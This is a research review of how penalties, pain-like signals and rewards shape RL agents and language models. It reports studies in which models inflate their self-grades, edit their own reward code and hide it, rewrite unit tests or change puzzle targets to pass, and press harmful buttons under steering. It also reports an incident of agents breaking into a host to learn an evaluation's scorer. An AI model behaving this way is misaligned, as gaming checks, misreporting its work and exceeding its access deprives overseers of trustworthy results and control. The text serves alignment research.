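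Lowering the gain at the right time can also be useful. In another experiment, Balduzzi let hunger change the gain and made food scarcer in some episodes. All ten simulated bodies learned to rest less when they were hungrier. The pain from their receptors fell, but the total hurt barely changed, because more of the penalty for injury now came through the signal of the falling reserve. The hungrier bodies kept foraging, but they also lost more tissue.

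Living brains also adjust pain, according to Seymour's review *Pain*, which treats pain as a signal for learning and control. The brain reduces pain when escape or a large reward matters more. In theory, it should also strengthen a brief pain when the animal can learn much about its cause and act on what it learns. Seymour warns that suppressing pain may also suppress the information it carries. The proposed solution is that the nervous system processes the unpleasantness of pain partly separately from details such as its location, so it can reduce the unpleasantness while preserving much of the detail.

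### Agents in persistent pain

Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, built agents that could not adjust their pain weight, and some could not relieve their pain by any action. Each agent lived on a grid of 49 squares, one of which held food, and its true score was the number of steps it spent on the food. In the stable world, the agent lived for 2,500 steps and the food never moved. In the changing world, the agent lived for 5,000 steps and the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps.

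The agents learned by Q-learning, from a reward of their own:

w₁ × Objective + w₂ × Expect + w₃ × Compare − w₄ × Pain

Objective is 1 when the agent is on the food and 0 elsewhere. Expect measures the outcome against what the agent expected, and Compare measures it against a fixed level of aspiration. Pain is the agent's estimate of the probability that it is in a hidden state called pain. At each step, the agent updates this estimate based on whether the first three terms add up to less than zero.

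In the normal pain model, a negative total is eight times as likely in the pain state as outside it, so the estimate follows events. In the chronic model, a negative total is equally likely in both states and tells the agent nothing. The published probabilities give an 80 per cent chance that pain continues and a 70 per cent chance that it starts, so the estimate p settles where

p = 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p)

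which is about 0.78. It also starts there. The chronic agent therefore pays the same penalty at every step, whatever it does.

The table gives the average number of steps on food for the best agent of each kind.

| Terms in the reward besides pain | Stable: no pain | Stable: normal | Stable: chronic | Changing: no pain | Changing: normal | Changing: chronic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 1,859 | 2,280 | 2,266 | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
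| Objective, Expect | 1,973 | 2,296 | 2,295 | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
| Compare | 2,272 | 2,269 | 2,270 | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |
| All three | 2,291 | 2,311 | 2,301 | 4,195 | 4,210 | 4,236 |

In the stable world, the normal and chronic pain models did about equally well. In the changing world, chronic pain did much better unless the reward included Compare. This is possible because a constant penalty can change how quickly an agent finds a good policy, even though it doesn't change how policies rank.

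The best chronic agent with only the Objective term had w₁ = 0.7 and w₄ = 0.9. Its pain subtracts 0.9 × 0.78, or about 0.7 points, at every step, so its total reward is 0 on the food and −0.7 on every other square. If its Q-values start at 0, any action it hasn't tried looks better than those it has tried away from the food, so it keeps exploring. By Wiewiora's theorem, with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.7 per step has exactly the same effect on learning as starting every Q-value 70 points higher. This makes every untried action look as good as staying on the food forever would be without the pain, which is also worth 70 points.

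The best normal-pain agent in the same group never had a negative food reward, so its estimate of pain settled at about 0.05. That is equivalent to raising its starting Q-values by about half the value of permanent food. This smaller increase may be why it found less food.

Petrowski and Gašić interpret the chronic agent more psychologically, as seeking relief much as an addict does. They also observe that its pain works almost like a constant deduction, similar to the fixed aspiration level in Compare. This would explain why adding pain made so little difference to agents that already had Compare.

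The researchers chose the weights by testing 312,130 reward functions in each world and keeping those that led to the most food. An agent that set w₄ to maximise its own reward would have chosen 0. The best chronic agent with only the Objective term spent 83 per cent of its life on food, yet its lifetime reward was about −600. The same behaviour with w₄ at 0 would have earned it about +2,900. But the best agent without pain found less than half as much food, so choosing the weight that maximised reward would have led to a worse result. A badly chosen weight is risky too, since the chronic model also produced the worst agents across all the reward functions with Objective and Expect.

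### A signal the agent forgets

An agent can also lose a penalty by forgetting it. Maass tested this on 2,000 simulated floor layers, each with knees that wore at a different, hidden rate. A worker could learn how durable their knees were only by wearing them out. The best-paid work did the most damage, and it hurt only while the worker was doing it. Each year, the worker chose shares aⱼ of eight kinds of work to

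maximise Σ aⱼyⱼ, subject to Σ aⱼcⱼ ≤ τ

where yⱼ is the pay for each kind of work, cⱼ is the pain the worker remembers from it, and τ is a ceiling on total pain. Maass based the ceiling on measurements of when cartilage begins to fail, so the worker could not raise it.

| Worker | Age at which the career ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Feels nothing and works at full effort | 55.2 | 33.7 |
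| Feels pain but remembers only the last year | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels pain and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares the knees from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

A worker with no memory gained nothing from feeling pain. By the time it chose the next year's work, the heavy work seemed painless again, so the ceiling never restricted it. A worker that remembered only the last year gave up the heavy work and went back to it 6.6 times in a career. In both cases, the worker felt the pain at full strength and could not reduce it, but the pain had little or no effect on later decisions.

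Whether an agent benefits from feeling and remembering pain depends on its environment. Memory reduced the service life of a simulated care robot by about 34 months out of 323, because the robot could read at once how damaging every activity was and had no need to remember it. When Maass used a work rule to cap every floor layer's exposure, feeling and remembering pain shortened careers by an average of one year.

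### Would an agent mute its own pain?

The shortcut example is a version of an older argument about pain. If an agent dislikes pain for its own sake, it has a reason to get rid of it, and dulling the pain is often easier than avoiding the injury. So an agent that can alter its own pain mechanism will mute it and lose whatever protection the pain gave. The first step is plausible even on a sceptical view of consciousness. Seymour argues that if conscious pain were only a by-product of brain activity, people who perceived it would still avoid it in future, given the choice.

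The usual reply is that muting pain is disastrous. *The Consciousness of Pain* points to people with congenital insensitivity to pain, who suffer severe tissue damage and die much younger than others, and to osteoarthritis patients, whose joints deteriorate faster if they take anti-inflammatory drugs. It also notes that excessive sensitivity is far more common than insensitivity, and suggests this makes evolutionary sense because insensitivity does more harm.

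This evidence shows that muting pain is a bad policy for the person who does it, but it doesn't show that an agent able to mute its pain would choose not to. People with congenital insensitivity never made the choice, and osteoarthritis patients who chose to reduce their pain sometimes damaged their joints as a result. Most people keep a working pain system partly because they can't switch it off. *The value of consciousness* argues that evolution calibrated good and bad feelings over many generations by how well they served survival and reproduction. Evolution therefore resembles the outside process in the example, which evaluates the weight by its results.

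The reply also assumes that the damage affects the agent. Suppose the agent has ten runs. The shortcut gives 5 points but disables the agent for all remaining runs, while the safe route gives 1 point per run. An agent that looks ahead takes the safe route even with w at 0, because it earns 10 points that way instead of 5. Now suppose the shortcut damages the designer's records instead of the agent. With w at 0, the agent earns 50 points from ten shortcuts and 10 from ten safe runs. The comparison with congenital insensitivity doesn't apply to this case, because muting the penalty never harms the agent.

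People with congenital insensitivity to pain also lack both the information that an injury has happened and the hurt that makes it matter. In a rarer condition, pain asymbolia, patients register pain but don't mind it. Maass separated the information from the hurt in a simulated fleet of machines. Each machine had one hidden type of work that it could not tolerate, and it was written off after its third incident. A fleet trained with the damage signal, a memory and a weight on felt damage lost 15 per cent of its machines. Without the signal it lost 55 per cent, and without the memory 53 per cent. Without the weight it lost 9 per cent, which was not a statistically clear difference from 15.

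Maass explains that the penalty's weight made no difference because a machine that was written off stopped earning, so damage already lowered its reward. The machines didn't need the penalty as long as they still had the information about damage. People may do worse without the hurt of pain, since Balduzzi notes that patients with asymbolia often fail to withdraw from harm.

### Pain as a price for control

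In *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021) ask why pain hurts if information can do so much. A self-driving car whose reward function values avoiding danger would seem to do well without feeling anything. In people, a reflex pulls the hand away from a thorn without the feeling of pain. Learning to avoid thorns and working out which action caused the harm require only information. They conclude that the feeling of pain must serve some other function.

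The proposal comes from the theory of honest signalling in biology. When a parent brings food to the nest, the chicks compete for it by begging. Loud begging uses energy, and a hungry chick gains more from the food than a full one does, so the parent can treat loud begging as evidence of hunger. If begging took no energy, every chick would beg as loudly as possible and the parent could not tell from the noise which ones were hungry.

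Kolodny and colleagues apply this idea inside a single brain. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic evaluates them. They imagine several actors bidding for control of behaviour, and suggest that pain reflects the penalties the system imposes on their bids. These penalties discourage exaggerated bids, which helps the system learn.

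In a small invented model, an actor with need n gains nb from a bid of b and incurs a penalty of kb²/2. Its best bid is then n/k.

| Cost rates | Bid of the actor with need 6 | Bid of the actor with need 3 | Higher bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 for both | 6 | 3 | Need 6 |
| k = 0.5 for both | 12 | 6 | Need 6 |
| k = 1 for need 6, k = 0.25 for need 3 | 6 | 12 | Need 3 |

An actor that can reduce its own penalty for bidding can outbid an actor with twice its need. If both penalties fall equally, the actor with the greater need still bids higher, as long as neither reaches the maximum bid. If the penalty is zero, both bid the maximum, and their bids don't show which need is greater. So the proposal requires a penalty that no single actor can reduce, but the system as a whole may still adjust it. That requirement is compatible with a brain that turns pain down during an escape.

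Honest bidding between the parts of an agent would not make the whole agent honest towards its designer, because it could still lower the penalty for all its parts or choose a shortcut that they all favour. The model would also work with a numerical penalty that the agent doesn't feel, so it gives a reason for an internal penalty without showing that the penalty has to hurt. Similarly, the evidence from asymbolia shows that the hurt can be separated from the information, which the proposal needs, but it doesn't show that actors in the brain bid for control.

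### The welfare objection

If an artificial agent could feel its penalties, making them impossible to mute might be cruel. Agarwal and Edelman argued in 2020 that AI systems may be able to function well without suffering, and that designers should not make them suffer. They build on the work of the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who holds that suffering involves negative feelings the subject cannot escape. On that view, preventing an agent from reducing the weight of a felt penalty helps to create suffering. Kolodny and colleagues report that Metzinger has also claimed that suffering is functionally necessary for truly intelligent behaviour. The chronic-pain agents only weakly support that claim, because higher starting Q-values would have produced the same exploration without any negative reward. The concern about cruelty does not apply if the agent feels nothing, which Balduzzi argues is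 true of language models (evidence about pain-like states in them is a separate matter). He also holds that an agent feels a signal only while the signal changes, which would mean that even a conscious agent would not feel a perfectly constant penalty.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trains agents that differ only in whether they can remove a penalty. Balduzzi changed the objective that trained the gain, Petrowski and Gašić fixed the weight during each agent's life, and Maass removed the signal, the memory or the weight from outside the agent. Metoyer's runs with and without a reset button come closer, but the button cleared artificial needs, not a penalty for misconduct.

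The comparison would also have to give both agents a second way to avoid the penalty. Suppose that in the original example the agent can hide all the damage from its sensors for a deduction of 1 point. An agent that can set w to 0 has no reason to hide the damage, so it takes the shortcut, for a true value of −3. An agent with w locked at 1 scores 4 points if it takes the shortcut and hides the damage, and 1 if it takes the safe route, so it takes the shortcut and corrupts its sensors. The true value is then −4, including the deduction for hiding. If the deduction is more than 4 points, the locked agent takes the safe route and achieves a higher true value than the other agent. An experiment that tested only one deduction could therefore support either hypothesis, depending on its size.

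## Do language models act to stop a negative signal or to raise their own score?

A language model could escape a negative signal in several ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. While running, it could act to end an unpleasant internal state, even if doing so brings no reward at the time. It could learn in training to give its own work high grades, because those grades bring reward and the reward strengthens the habit. It could also tamper with the system that scores it, if it has a way to reach something the designer meant to protect.

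### Adding a pain direction to a running model

The small agents with an adjustable pain weight had a term for pain in their reward. A language model has no such term, so Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a representation of pain in its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes as it reads. They gave 25 openly available models 200 short sentences. Five categories described pain, including humiliation and grief as well as injury, and five were controls, such as fear, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. The pain direction is a difference between averages:

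v = mean activations for pain sentences − mean activations for control sentences

They then removed from v the patterns that varied most among the control sentences. With the more natural of their two sentence sets, a randomly chosen pain sentence scored higher along v than a randomly chosen control at least 93 per cent of the time in every model.

The pain direction has a good deal in common with fear. When Tagliabue and colleagues compared both pain and fear with neutral text, the similarity between the two directions was 0.58, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was only 0.12 for the original pain direction, partly because the fear sentences had been subtracted in computing it.

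They switched the state on by adding a multiple of v to the activations at one layer while the model was running. Given a neutral sentence about putting receipts in a drawer, followed by "I feel:", models with the added direction wrote about worthlessness and failure. The added state is a negative internal signal that the experimenter can end or leave on. It is not a penalty in the training sense, because the procedure does not lower a reward or change the model's parameters.

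### The relief button and the sham button

The button experiment used three Qwen 2.5 models, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The models normally answered that an AI feels no pain, so Tagliabue and colleagues first trained them to stop giving that reply. Each model then chose between two buttons, one of which was described as relieving the model's pain. In some trials, pressing this button removed the added direction. In others, a sham button had the same description but no effect. The prompt never indicated whether the direction was on.

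The researchers varied what the other button offered. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model pressed the relief button. The last two columns cover choices made after a first press, with the pain direction on at the start.

| Model | Other button | First choice, nothing added | First choice, pain direction | Again after real relief | Again after sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
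| 7B | Does nothing | 98.5 | 92.1 | 99.7 | 97.2 |
| 7B | Grants the user's request | 66.6 | 65.3 | 94.4 | 92.5 |
| 7B | Gives the user a better answer | 21.8 | 15.6 | 38.3 | 85.5 |
| 32B | Does nothing | 86.4 | 55.7 | 98.8 | 97.9 |
| 32B | Grants the user's request | 58.9 | 48.3 | 76.7 | 89.3 |
| 32B | Gives the user a better answer | 0.2 | 6.7 | 25.0 | 61.1 |
| 72B | Does nothing | 100.0 | 76.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 |
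| 72B | Grants the user's request | 73.0 | 55.9 | 77.5 | 90.1 |
| 72B | Gives the user a better answer | 2.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 88.9 |

All three models pressed the relief button less when the alternative was worth more to the user, with or without the added state. The pain direction clearly raised the rate of first presses in only one of the nine rows, where the 72B model's rate rose from 2.7 to 40.9 per cent. A random direction of the same size raised it from 2.7 to 28.4 per cent.

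In some trials, the button that offered relief also did damage, such as deleting the user's files or photographs of the user's children. The two larger models chose these buttons in at most 4 per cent of trials without an added direction, and in 25 to 71 per cent with the pain direction. They pressed again in 24 to 72 per cent of trials if the first press had removed the direction, and in 88 to 97 per cent if the button was a sham.

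The first version of the paper, from September 2026, concluded that the models were acting to stop the negative signal. If that were correct, the sham trials would have supported the hypothesis that a signal the agent cannot remove drives it to other harmful behaviour.

### What the sham comparison can show

Trials with real and sham buttons are identical until the first press, so any later difference between them must come from removing the direction. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the model's choices depend on whether the direction is on, but it doesn't show that the model acts in order to turn the direction off.

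Suppose the added direction only makes a model reckless, and the model presses the harmful button for that reason. A real press removes the direction and the recklessness with it, so the model mostly stops pressing. After a sham press the direction is still on, so the model keeps pressing. This model isn't pressing for relief, but it produces the same gap between real and sham buttons as a model that is.

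A random direction helps to separate the explanations, because it has no particular connection with pain. In the 32B model, the gap on the next choice was 58 percentage points with the pain direction and 52 with a random one. The current version of *The Pain Axis* accordingly withdraws the claim that the choices track relief. Further trials on the 32B model, with an alternative that did nothing, point the same way:

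| Description of the button | Nothing added | Random direction | Pain direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieves the model's pain | 86% | 81% | 56% |
| Relieves the model's pain but deletes the user's photos | 0% | 15% | 55% |
| Deletes the user's photos, with no relief promised | 0% | 13% | 75% |

A model seeking relief should press a harmless relief button more often when the pain direction is on, and should lose interest in the harmful button when it no longer offers relief. The 32B model did the opposite in both cases. Allchin and colleagues, in an independent replication, also concluded that the choices did not depend on relief.

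The model did not clearly prefer harm either. When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the 32B model with the pain direction named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52 per cent of prompts. In 88 per cent of trials, it chose to delete its own weights, the parameters that make up the model, over turning on a desk lamp. The direction seems to make the model's choices depend less on their consequences, whoever they affect.

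General confusion does not fully explain the behaviour, at least in the 32B model. That model still answered 99.6 per cent of simple two-option questions correctly, although the 72B model's accuracy fell from 100 to 76.5 per cent. With a sadness direction of the same size, the 32B model deleted the photos instead of turning on the lamp in only 10 per cent of trials, compared with 83 per cent for pain.

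These effects occurred only when the signal was artificially strong. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal. At one and a half times the strength, choices depended on which button came first. When users insulted or manipulated the model in conversation, the pain direction became active without any intervention, but the model never chose the harmful button in 560 first choices.

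Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the direction might correspond to passive coping, the behaviour of animals that stop trying to escape after shocks they could not avoid. That would fit the fall in harmless relief presses. It would also mean that a persistent negative signal can reduce attempts to remove it, a possibility neither rival hypothesis includes. But steering could also have caused the fall by disrupting decisions, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

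### A negative state that one model does remove

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) found a different result with a different direction. Berg and Kaiser used passages about states such as dread and contentment to build a valence direction, which runs from bad to good. They told OLMo-2-32B, another openly available model, that an unexplained "adjustment" would affect its internals, and gave it one tool to apply the adjustment and another to clear it from the next reply. The adjustment then returned by default every round, so the model had to keep clearing it to avoid it.

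The model used the clearing tool on about 35 per cent of turns with the negative direction at full strength, about 21 per cent at half strength, about 7 per cent with random directions, and 4 to 5 per cent with positive ones. This is better evidence of relief-seeking than the results with the harmful buttons, because the tool was not described as giving relief and the model used it more when the negative state was stronger.

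The result may still have another cause: a model in a negative state could be more inclined to call anything named "reset", just as the pain direction pushed Qwen towards harmful buttons. Comparing the working tool with a sham would show whether the model responds to the tool's effect, but the Qwen trials showed why a test with a random direction would also be necessary.

Berg and Kaiser found little sign that the model sought a positive state for its own sake. It applied the positive adjustment in 13.5 per cent of conversations, compared with 10 per cent when the researchers had imposed no state beforehand, a difference that chance could easily explain. On this evidence, the model sometimes removes a bad state without also seeking good ones, so removing a negative signal doesn't necessarily reflect a general drive for reward.

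Models also don't always act to remove a negative state. When Tagliabue and colleagues ran the same tool test on OLMo-2 with their pain direction, the model cleared it on only 2 to 5 per cent of turns, compared with 7 to 9 per cent for random directions. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will try to stop a signal because its content is unpleasant.

Training may create the tendency to avoid negative states. In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser had models read identical descriptions of two invented places and added the valence direction during only one of them. Five of the seven models later favoured the place they had read about with the positive direction, or avoided the one with the negative direction, even though the direction was now off. In OLMo-2, this effect was small before preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and appeared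 mostly during it. The valence direction already existed before this stage, so preference training seems to have connected it to the model's choices.

### Why a button press is not evidence of experience

Several processes that involve no feeling could lead a model to press a button. Even with no injected pain to relieve, the two larger Qwen models pressed a harmless button labelled as pain relief in 86 to 100 per cent of trials, so the wording and their training were enough. In an earlier study, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), the pain was only a described penalty in a points game, yet several models gave up points to avoid it when it was described as intense.

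If a direction is injected, the prompt doesn't have to mention pain, but the direction could activate a concept of pain, or the role of a character in pain, without putting the model in pain. Berg and Kaiser also found that the hidden state worked about as well when the text described someone else's visit to the invented place, so the model seems to have stored the state mainly as a good or bad quality of the place.

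Asking a model doesn't settle the question. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected the same pain direction into three models and asked them what had changed. Qwen 2.5 32B never named pain in 2,880 trials, yet it deleted the user's photographs instead of turning on a lamp in 80 to 83 per cent of trials when the direction was injected. A simple classifier could use the activations to distinguish injected pain from sadness almost perfectly. With a small amount of extra training, the 7B and 8B models learned to report the state on every test task.

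A model's report of an internal signal would show that it can read its activations, but not that it feels them. The lack of reports from the untrained models doesn't show that they feel nothing, either. An internal signal can change what a model does without the model mentioning it, so designers responsible for oversight have to test behaviour directly.

### Training a model on its own grades

In the button and tool experiments, pressing brought the model no reward. Africa and Ting instead tested what reward does when the model controls it. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news stories. Each training run had 500 rounds and one of these arrangements:

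| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What determines its reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external measure of accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | The same external measure |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade, from 0 to 1 |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of linking the grade to the reward. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus average accuracy. On summaries, inflation reached about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, it was near zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic.

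Their theory explains why summaries were affected most. A top grade always gives a reward of 1, so if honest work gets an average reward of at most r, giving a top grade raises the average by at least 1 − r. Llama's accuracy on summaries was about 0.20 in the Control condition, so it could gain about 0.80 by inflating the grade. An agent with an honest accuracy of 0.95 would gain only 0.05.

Grade inflation also affected performance on the task. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's accuracy on summaries was a quarter of what it achieved with an external reward. The algorithm reinforced whichever answers the model graded highly, whether or not they were good. Once nearly every grade was close to 1, the advantages shrank and the model had little to learn from. However, a model can learn to inflate its grades and do the task at the same time. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic and still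 got 75 per cent of the answers right.

Africa and Ting scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts overlap with a reference text, so a good summary in different words can score poorly. This may explain some of the apparent overconfidence in the Honest condition, but it doesn't explain the extra inflation in the Selfgrade condition, which used the same measure.

None of the conditions included a penalty, but the same arithmetic applies if one is added. Suppose a model gets 20 per cent of its answers right, and it earns 1 point for each answer it marks right and loses P points for each one it marks wrong. Honest grading then earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8P points per answer, while giving every answer the top grade earns 1. The gain from inflating grades is 0.8 + 0.8P, which is 1.6 points when P is 1 and 4.8 when P is 5. Because the model's own grade triggers the penalty, raising P makes dishonesty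 more attractive even if the model cannot change P.

### What cutting the link achieves

Basing the reward on an external measure, as in the Honest condition, removes the gain from inflating a grade but doesn't teach the model to grade accurately. Because the reward doesn't depend on the grade, its direct effect on the grade averages to zero, by the same cancellation that protects decoupled approval from tampering. Training on the answers can still shift the grades indirectly, since both come from the same network. But nothing in the reward corrects a model that starts out overconfident, which may be why inflation on summaries remained at 0.55.

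A designer who wants accurate grades has to reward accuracy, and one standard way is to subtract the squared error (g − r)² from the reward, where g is the model's grade for its own answer and r is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 20 per cent of the time then loses an average of 0.80 points if it always grades itself 1, but only 0.16 if it always grades itself 0.2. The grade affects the reward again, but only through a comparison with r, an outside measure that the model doesn't set.

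This protection also removes only the incentive that comes from the training reward. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it, even if the grades earn no reward. Their two small models had no opportunity to do this, so the experiment shows that removing the link between grades and reward reduces an immediate incentive to inflate grades, but it doesn't show that self-evaluation is then safe.

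### Tampering with a scorer the model does not control

In the Selfgrade condition, the model raised its reward by writing a number that the designer had asked it to write. Africa and Ting call this wireheading because the number was the reward, but the model did not have to break into a system or secretly change a program. Tampering with an external scoring system takes an additional step, such as editing the scorer or the record it reads. Some models in experiments by Denison and colleagues did this by rewriting their own reward code.

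Agents may interfere in this way to learn how scoring works as well as to change a score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed mainly motivated by understanding an evaluation's scorer, though the incident was not a test of penalties.

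Ignoring a model's self-grade gives no protection against input tampering, because an external scorer still needs evidence of what the model did.

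## Does penalising reward hacking reduce it when detection is reliable?

If a designer can identify every hack, a model can't avoid the penalty by hiding, so it must either stop hacking or accept the lower reward. In experiments with language models that came close to this condition, penalties reduced hacking. How much they reduced it depended on the size of the penalty, what the model had learned beforehand and how often it could succeed without hacking.

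### From flattery to reward tampering

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) reports an early experiment on whether training against mild cheating also prevents tampering. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that each offered a way to cheat. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then observed the model, without training it, on a final task where it had access to a version of its own code and could raise its reward by editing the reward function.

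The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the tampering in seven. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Denison and colleagues then tried to train the tampering away. Rewarding the model for being helpful, honest and harmless did not significantly change how often it tampered. Training it not to flatter users, a milder and more obvious form of cheating, reduced tampering substantially but not to zero, even though this training did not address tampering directly.

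The researchers didn't penalise the tampering itself, so the experiment doesn't show what effect such a penalty would have had. The conditions also made tampering more likely than in ordinary use, because the researchers told the model it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning.

### A puzzle with an editable test

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) penalised tampering in *Countdown-Code*. They gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two short Python files. The first contains a few numbers, a target and a blank where the model has to write an expression that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. The second contains the test that checks the expression. The model returns both files, so it can change anything in either.

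The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned answer, and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle. An answer is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. In runs without a remedy, the models trained on the proxy reward and a basic reward for correct formatting, and the researchers used the true reward only to measure results.

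One puzzle was to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. A model with 7 billion parameters tried some combinations, then rewrote the test to accept everything and submitted an empty answer. A model with 3 billion parameters changed the target to 175, which it could reach with 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Neither model found the solution to the original puzzle, 83 − 96/6 − 10 = 57.

### How a few bad examples spread

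Developers often train a model to imitate a stronger model's answers before they start reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Filtering this way is a common method of removing bad examples, but it kept the hacks because they pass the test too. About 1.2 per cent of the remaining examples, or fewer than 200, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution.

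Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. Training the models to imitate the o4-mini examples beforehand made several others hack too. Qwen2.5-7B hacked the most, in 96.3 per cent of final tests when it always chose the most likely next word and in 85 per cent when it sampled words according to their probabilities. Nearly all its hacks rewrote the test. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever hacked, even though it had imitated the same examples.

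The researchers also trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples containing 5, 10 or 20 per cent hacks. The models started hacking later with 5 per cent than with 10 or 20 per cent. Every set was the same size, so the difference must come from the proportion of hacks, not the amount of training.

GRPO trained the models on groups of eight attempts at the same puzzle. If a model hacks in 1.2 per cent of its attempts, about one group in eleven contains a hack. When the other seven attempts fail, the hack has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38, so training strongly reinforces the hack. A model that never tries the hack gets no such update, which may be why most models without the bad examples learned to solve the puzzles instead.

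### The remedies compared

Khalifa and colleagues tested four kinds of remedy on Qwen2.5-7B:

- *A flat penalty.* A detected hack earned 1 − p instead of 1, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. An honest solution still earned 1 and a failure 0.
- *A warning in the prompt.* The milder version asked the model not to modify the test and to use legitimate arithmetic. The stricter one added that any trick would invalidate the solution.
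- *Inoculation prompting.* During training, the prompt described the loophole and how to use it. The researchers removed this description before the final tests.
- *Filtering.* They deleted every hack from the o4-mini examples before the model imitated them, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

| Remedy | Hacking rate | True reward | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty | Below 20%, and lower with larger penalties | Recovers and keeps rising | A way to detect hacks in every training attempt |
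| Milder warning | Below 20% | About 0.4 | A description of what is forbidden |
| Stricter warning | Below 20% | Falls to 0 | A description of what is forbidden |
| Inoculation prompting | Close to 0 after the description is removed | Falls early, then partly recovers | A description of the exploit |
| Filtering | Close to 0 throughout | About 0.78 | A correct verdict on each example, once, before training |

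The warnings suppressed hacking faster than the penalties did, but with the stricter warning, the model stopped solving puzzles altogether. Judged by the hacking rate alone, that warning would have looked like a success.

Filtering the o4-mini answers gave the highest true reward of any remedy, and it acted before the model had learned the hack. However, it can only prevent hacks that the model would have learned by imitating those answers. It would not have helped two of the eight models, which discovered hacks during reinforcement learning without having imitated any o4-mini answers.

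### Why a partial penalty worked

The penalties in *Countdown-Code* were mild. Even with p = 0.75, a hack earned 0.25, more than an honest attempt that failed. The penalty could still discourage hacking because an honest solution earned more than a hack.

Suppose the model can solve a certain puzzle with probability s if it tries honestly. Its average reward for trying is then s, while a detected hack always earns 1 − p. Honest work is better when

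s > 1 − p

With a penalty of p = 0.25, solving a puzzle honestly has a higher expected reward than hacking only if the model succeeds more than 75 per cent of the time; with p = 0.75, that threshold falls to 25 per cent. This fits the finding that larger penalties suppressed hacking more. It also suggests that the remaining hacks would be concentrated on the hardest puzzles, although the published results don't break down hacks by difficulty.

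The same threshold appears in the GRPO updates. The table below, which omits the formatting reward, shows a hard puzzle on which one attempt succeeds honestly, one is a hack and six fail.

| Penalty p | Reward for the hack | Advantage of the honest solution | Advantage of the hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | +2.03 | +1.38 | −0.57 |
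| 0.5 | 0.5 | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | +2.56 | +0.28 | −0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

At each of the three penalties that Khalifa and colleagues used, training still makes the hack more likely on this puzzle, but by less as the penalty grows. The hack's advantage becomes negative only when the penalty p exceeds about 0.86. On an easier puzzle, with six honest solutions, one hack and one failure, even a penalty of 0.25 gives the hack a negative advantage.

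If no attempt solves the puzzle honestly, a penalty below 1 has no effect. In a group of one hack and seven failures, the hack gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0.75 or 0.25, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A designer who expects many unsolvable tasks should therefore make a hack score no higher than a failure.

The timing of the penalty matters for a similar reason. Khalifa and colleagues applied it while the model still rarely hacked. Suppose a designer instead waited until the model hacked in 85 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts were independent, about 27 per cent of groups would consist entirely of hacks, and the penalty would cancel out there. In many other groups, all the other attempts would be failures, so the hacks would still be reinforced. The penalty would therefore work more slowly than if the designer had applied it from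 the beginning, and might not work at all on hard puzzles.

### Did the penalty move the cheating elsewhere?

A penalty on one hack can make another more common, as in the softmax example with hacks A and B. Khalifa and colleagues looked for cheating on ordinary programming exercises that they had not trained the model on. The model could see up to three tests for each exercise, and others were hidden. The typical hack was to hard-code the expected answers to the visible tests.

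The hacking rate is the share of solutions passing the visible tests that were hacks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 3 per cent before this training and 38 per cent after reinforcement learning without a penalty. The rate fell to 15 per cent as the penalty in the arithmetic task increased. On a harder set of exercises from LeetCode, it fell from 14 to 3 per cent.

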